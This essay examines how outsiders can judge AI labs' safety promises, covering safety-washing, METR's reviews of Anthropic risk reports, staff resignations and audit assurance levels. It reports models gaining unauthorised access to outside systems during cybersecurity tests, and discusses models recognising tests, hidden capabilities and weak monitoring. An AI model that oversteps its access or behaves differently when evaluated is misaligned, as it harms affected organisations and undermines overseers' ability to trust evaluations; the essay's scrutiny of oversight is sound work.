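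King and Lenox could measure emissions in pounds at thousands of plants, but only a dozen or so AI companies have published safety frameworks, and there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. A chemical plant also pollutes every day, so a broken promise soon shows up in the data. The worst harms that AI labs promise to prevent may never occur, even at a careless lab, or may occur only once. The chemical industry's experience is good evidence that companies can join a safety programme without improving, but it doesn't show how many AI labs have done so.

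### How a list of questions becomes a checklist

Once labs know what outsiders will ask, they can prepare the answers without changing anything else. For example, outsiders might ask who besides the chief executive can stop a release. A lab could create a release safety board and publish its charter and the names of its members. If the board has no staff and first sees each model two days before launch, it will rarely stop a release. The lab can still answer the question truthfully, and may well earn the point on a tracker that scores labs' answers.

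Carmakers faced a similar temptation because regulators always ran the same emissions test in a laboratory. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

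Outsiders can ask a lab about events instead of structures, for example, "What did your safety board ask you to change before the last launch?" The lab needs a new answer after every launch. If the board never asks for anything, the lab must either admit this or make up an answer that board members could contradict.

Critics use "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing because people disagree about which safety work matters. A lab that spends heavily on preventing hateful or biased answers may sincerely regard this as safety work, while someone worried about human extinction may regard it as a distraction. A fair accuser would name the misleading claim and the fact that contradicts it.

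Even an insincere policy may do some good, because other people can use it later. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found something similar in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), a study of government repression from 1976 to 1999. Many governments ratified human rights treaties for show, and ratification alone did not improve their conduct. But countries with stronger links to international civil society treated people better, and the treaties gave campaigners a standard to cite.

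California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the same mechanism, alleging that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. A lab may also hire people to run a policy it adopted for show, and they may take the job seriously. These are good reasons to want written policies even from labs one distrusts. But a written policy helps in these ways only if its wording is clear enough to enforce and the lab doesn't rewrite it first.

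### Sincere labs that can't do what they promise

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated values, including its large computing deals and its leaked draft bill. Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had hurt the company commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his list included strict biological filters, a delayed model, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these hurt the company substantially, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

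Such a list is evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but caring may not be enough. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks good if the problem mainly requires operational excellence and concern for the future. If the technical problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

Some of the people working on those problems say openly that they haven't solved them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He had written an earlier version for Anthropic colleagues, so this wasn't just a statement for the public.

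Measuring the problem is also difficult. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each method falls short. One difficulty with tests is that a model may recognise them. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether a lab's training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. A lab could therefore report excellent scores in good faith and be wrong about what they mean.

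*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* sets a demanding standard for any organisation trying to build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it in November 2017, before any lab had a safety framework. It begins with Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general in the First World War who kept ordering frontal assaults on trenches defended by machine guns. When morale collapsed, he executed his own soldiers for cowardice. Cadorna was committed, but his methods could not work against the new weapons.

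| Dimension | What the project needs | What an outsider could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Trustworthy people in legal and practical control | Legal control, from charters and company filings |
| Research closure | The ability to keep dangerous discoveries from spreading | Whether the lab publishes such research, but not what it withholds |
| Strong operational security | Protection against theft of its models and code | Little, except when a breach becomes public |
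| Common good commitment | A credible commitment to benefit everyone | Something, from what the lab has given up |
| Alignment mindset | Deep technical understanding of the dangers among people with real authority | Who has authority, but not how well they understand |
| Requisite resources | Enough computing power, talent and time to do the work safely | What the lab says it has allocated, but not whether it is enough |

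Simple questions are most useful for assessing control and motive. They are nearly useless for assessing alignment mindset, because even a confident lay reader can't tell a deep answer from a fluent one. A reporter could ask several independent researchers to judge the same technical answer, but they disagree about how hard alignment is, so they would partly be judging whether the lab shares their view.

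Yudkowsky's standard also conflicts with the usual demand for openness. A lab with good research closure and operational security would refuse many questions about its work. If outsiders treated those refusals as signs of bad faith, they would penalise the lab for meeting two of the six requirements.

### False alarms and honest mistakes

Careful labs can also look evasive when their lawyers or security staff tell them to say little, or when a press officer can't find the right person before the reporter's deadline.

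When most labs are careful, even a moderately suspicious answer will usually come from a careful one. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 labs are careful, and that 30% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones reply tersely to a question. Someone who asks all 100 will get 24 terse replies from careful labs and 12 from careless ones. Careless labs are twice as likely to reply tersely, but two-thirds of the terse replies still come from careful labs. A terse reply is therefore a reason to ask a second question, but not yet to publish an accusation.

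The opposite mistake is to believe a sincere answer from someone who doesn't know the truth. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts quickly. A reporter who asked that day how many such incidents Anthropic had found would have been told three, even if the search had missed some.

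There were at least four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found another incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed more closely. The search found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

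Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In a letter to Congress, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but it later walked this back. Calvin listed this among his criticisms, and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. The first account was partly right, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet when they were told they were in a simulation, but a legislator who relied on it would have had too simple a picture.

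A larger gap lasted 11 months. Constantin reported that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the company's bioweapon classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A blogger's reading of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The company then raised its previous rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

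This is decoupling without any apparent intention to deceive. If an outsider had asked in the spring whether the filters were running, an Anthropic executive could have sincerely said yes, but that sincerity would not have helped the outsider learn whether the filters were on.

An outsider can reduce this problem by also asking, "How did you check, and what did the check leave out?" In July, that question might have prompted Anthropic to look for transcripts its search had missed. The answer can also reveal that nobody has checked. But the lab still has to do the checking, and it may not know what it has left out.

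### What METR learned from inside

Inside access lets an evaluator see some of what a company has overlooked or withheld. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Stein-Perlman had emailed a list of questions two years earlier and received one personal reply, but no answers.

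METR's next review concerned the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and its summary counted one missing response as a "no". A reader who saw only that summary could not have spotted the mistake. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

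In August Anthropic made a broader argument about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026). It claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hadn't noticed. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. The company rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

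METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

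Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If an outsider had asked "Do you monitor your models for misbehaviour?", Anthropic could truthfully have said yes and pointed to a long description of how it does so. No question that could be answered from public records would have shown how well the monitoring worked.

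The reason for a low risk rating can matter more than the rating itself. Risk may stay low as models become more capable if effective safeguards are keeping it low, but if the current model just isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating could be out of date after one launch. Anthropic and METR would both have answered yes to "Is the risk low?", and an outsider who stopped there would have missed their disagreement.

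Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments. Reading one unredacted document changed their view of the monitoring, so a fuller inspection might change it again, in either direction.

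Two weeks later METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, this time with much more access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold can look firm in a policy even when two groups of experts with the same evidence disagree about whether a model has reached it. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the accompanying assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

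ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. Amodei had spent the autumn calling for the industry to slow down, which is compatible with the speed-up because he wants companies to slow down together. But the public could not have measured the speed-up from launch dates.

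Inside evaluators have their own weaknesses. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and thinks METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the same rules. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is evidence against the idea that it only says what the company wants, but a friendly evaluator might still be too slow to suspect dishonesty.

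Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" would be premature even if every evaluator were independent, because labs seldom make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. An auditor can still verify a clear claim, such as the date of a test. An outsider who hears that an auditor has approved a lab's safety case should therefore ask whether the auditor confirmed facts or agreed with a judgement.

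### What departing staff said in 2026

People who leave a lab can tell outsiders things that a press office or visiting evaluator wouldn't. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He was describing the pressure that produces fragile commitments, but he didn't name a promise the company had broken.

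Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave a much stronger warning when he resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who stayed, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. So a person can share much of Coxon's fear and still work at Anthropic. The two may have disagreed mainly about whether being at the frontier helps, as Amodei argues it does when critics accuse the company of racing.

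David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders use to check the company's promises. By early October he had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). A reporter could partly test this reply by asking which launch OpenAI last slowed and what its original date was.

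Resignations are weak evidence when nobody knows how many people left contented. Any large company will have some unhappy former employees, and those who speak publicly are usually the most dissatisfied. Their accounts are stronger evidence when they describe something they handled themselves. For example, Robinson would know whether managers had removed a worrying passage from a system card, but his view of the company's culture could depend on which teams he dealt with. The most useful question to ask him would be "Which sentence in a published report would you have written differently, and who changed it?" A confidentiality agreement might prevent him from answering.

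Departures may also make the next problem harder to see. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many did, a lab would lose people who might have noticed a gap between its policy and its practice. Bengio's advice could still be right if their presence mainly helps the lab look responsible, but outsiders would depend more on auditors if they left.

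### Levels of assurance for AI audits

An audit can range from reading a company's report to searching its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the public how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines the levels mainly by how much auditors can see and how much they must trust the company.

| Level | How the auditors work | What an outsider could conclude | Feasible now? |
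|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine particular systems | The system probably has the stated properties, if the company was honest | Yes, this is the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | The company's practices probably match its claims, though it could still have hidden something important | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
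| AAL-3 | They take still less for granted | Serious deception is less likely than at AAL-2, but still possible | No |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out materially significant deception | The company did not mislead the auditors about anything important | No |

The second level would catch much of what simple questioning misses. Auditors would examine how a lab makes safety decisions and uses models internally, as well as the models it sells. They could interview staff and check records of how the lab divides its computing power. In 2023, an auditor with that access could have found out how much of the promised 20% of computing power OpenAI's safety team was receiving.

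Only the highest level of audit would let the public stop worrying about whether a lab is honest with its auditors, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit. Until someone can, audits reduce the public's dependence on a lab's sincerity but don't remove it, so a lab's past answers and conduct still matter even after an auditor has approved its safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing itself could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people who move between labs and auditors to observe a cooling-off period. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could benefit from more demand for their work. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but people who have tried to inspect labs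 also have direct experience of what labs can hide.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Once the White House accord's signatories name their auditors, anyone can ask each company which assurance level its audit will reach and which changes to its models would make the result expire.
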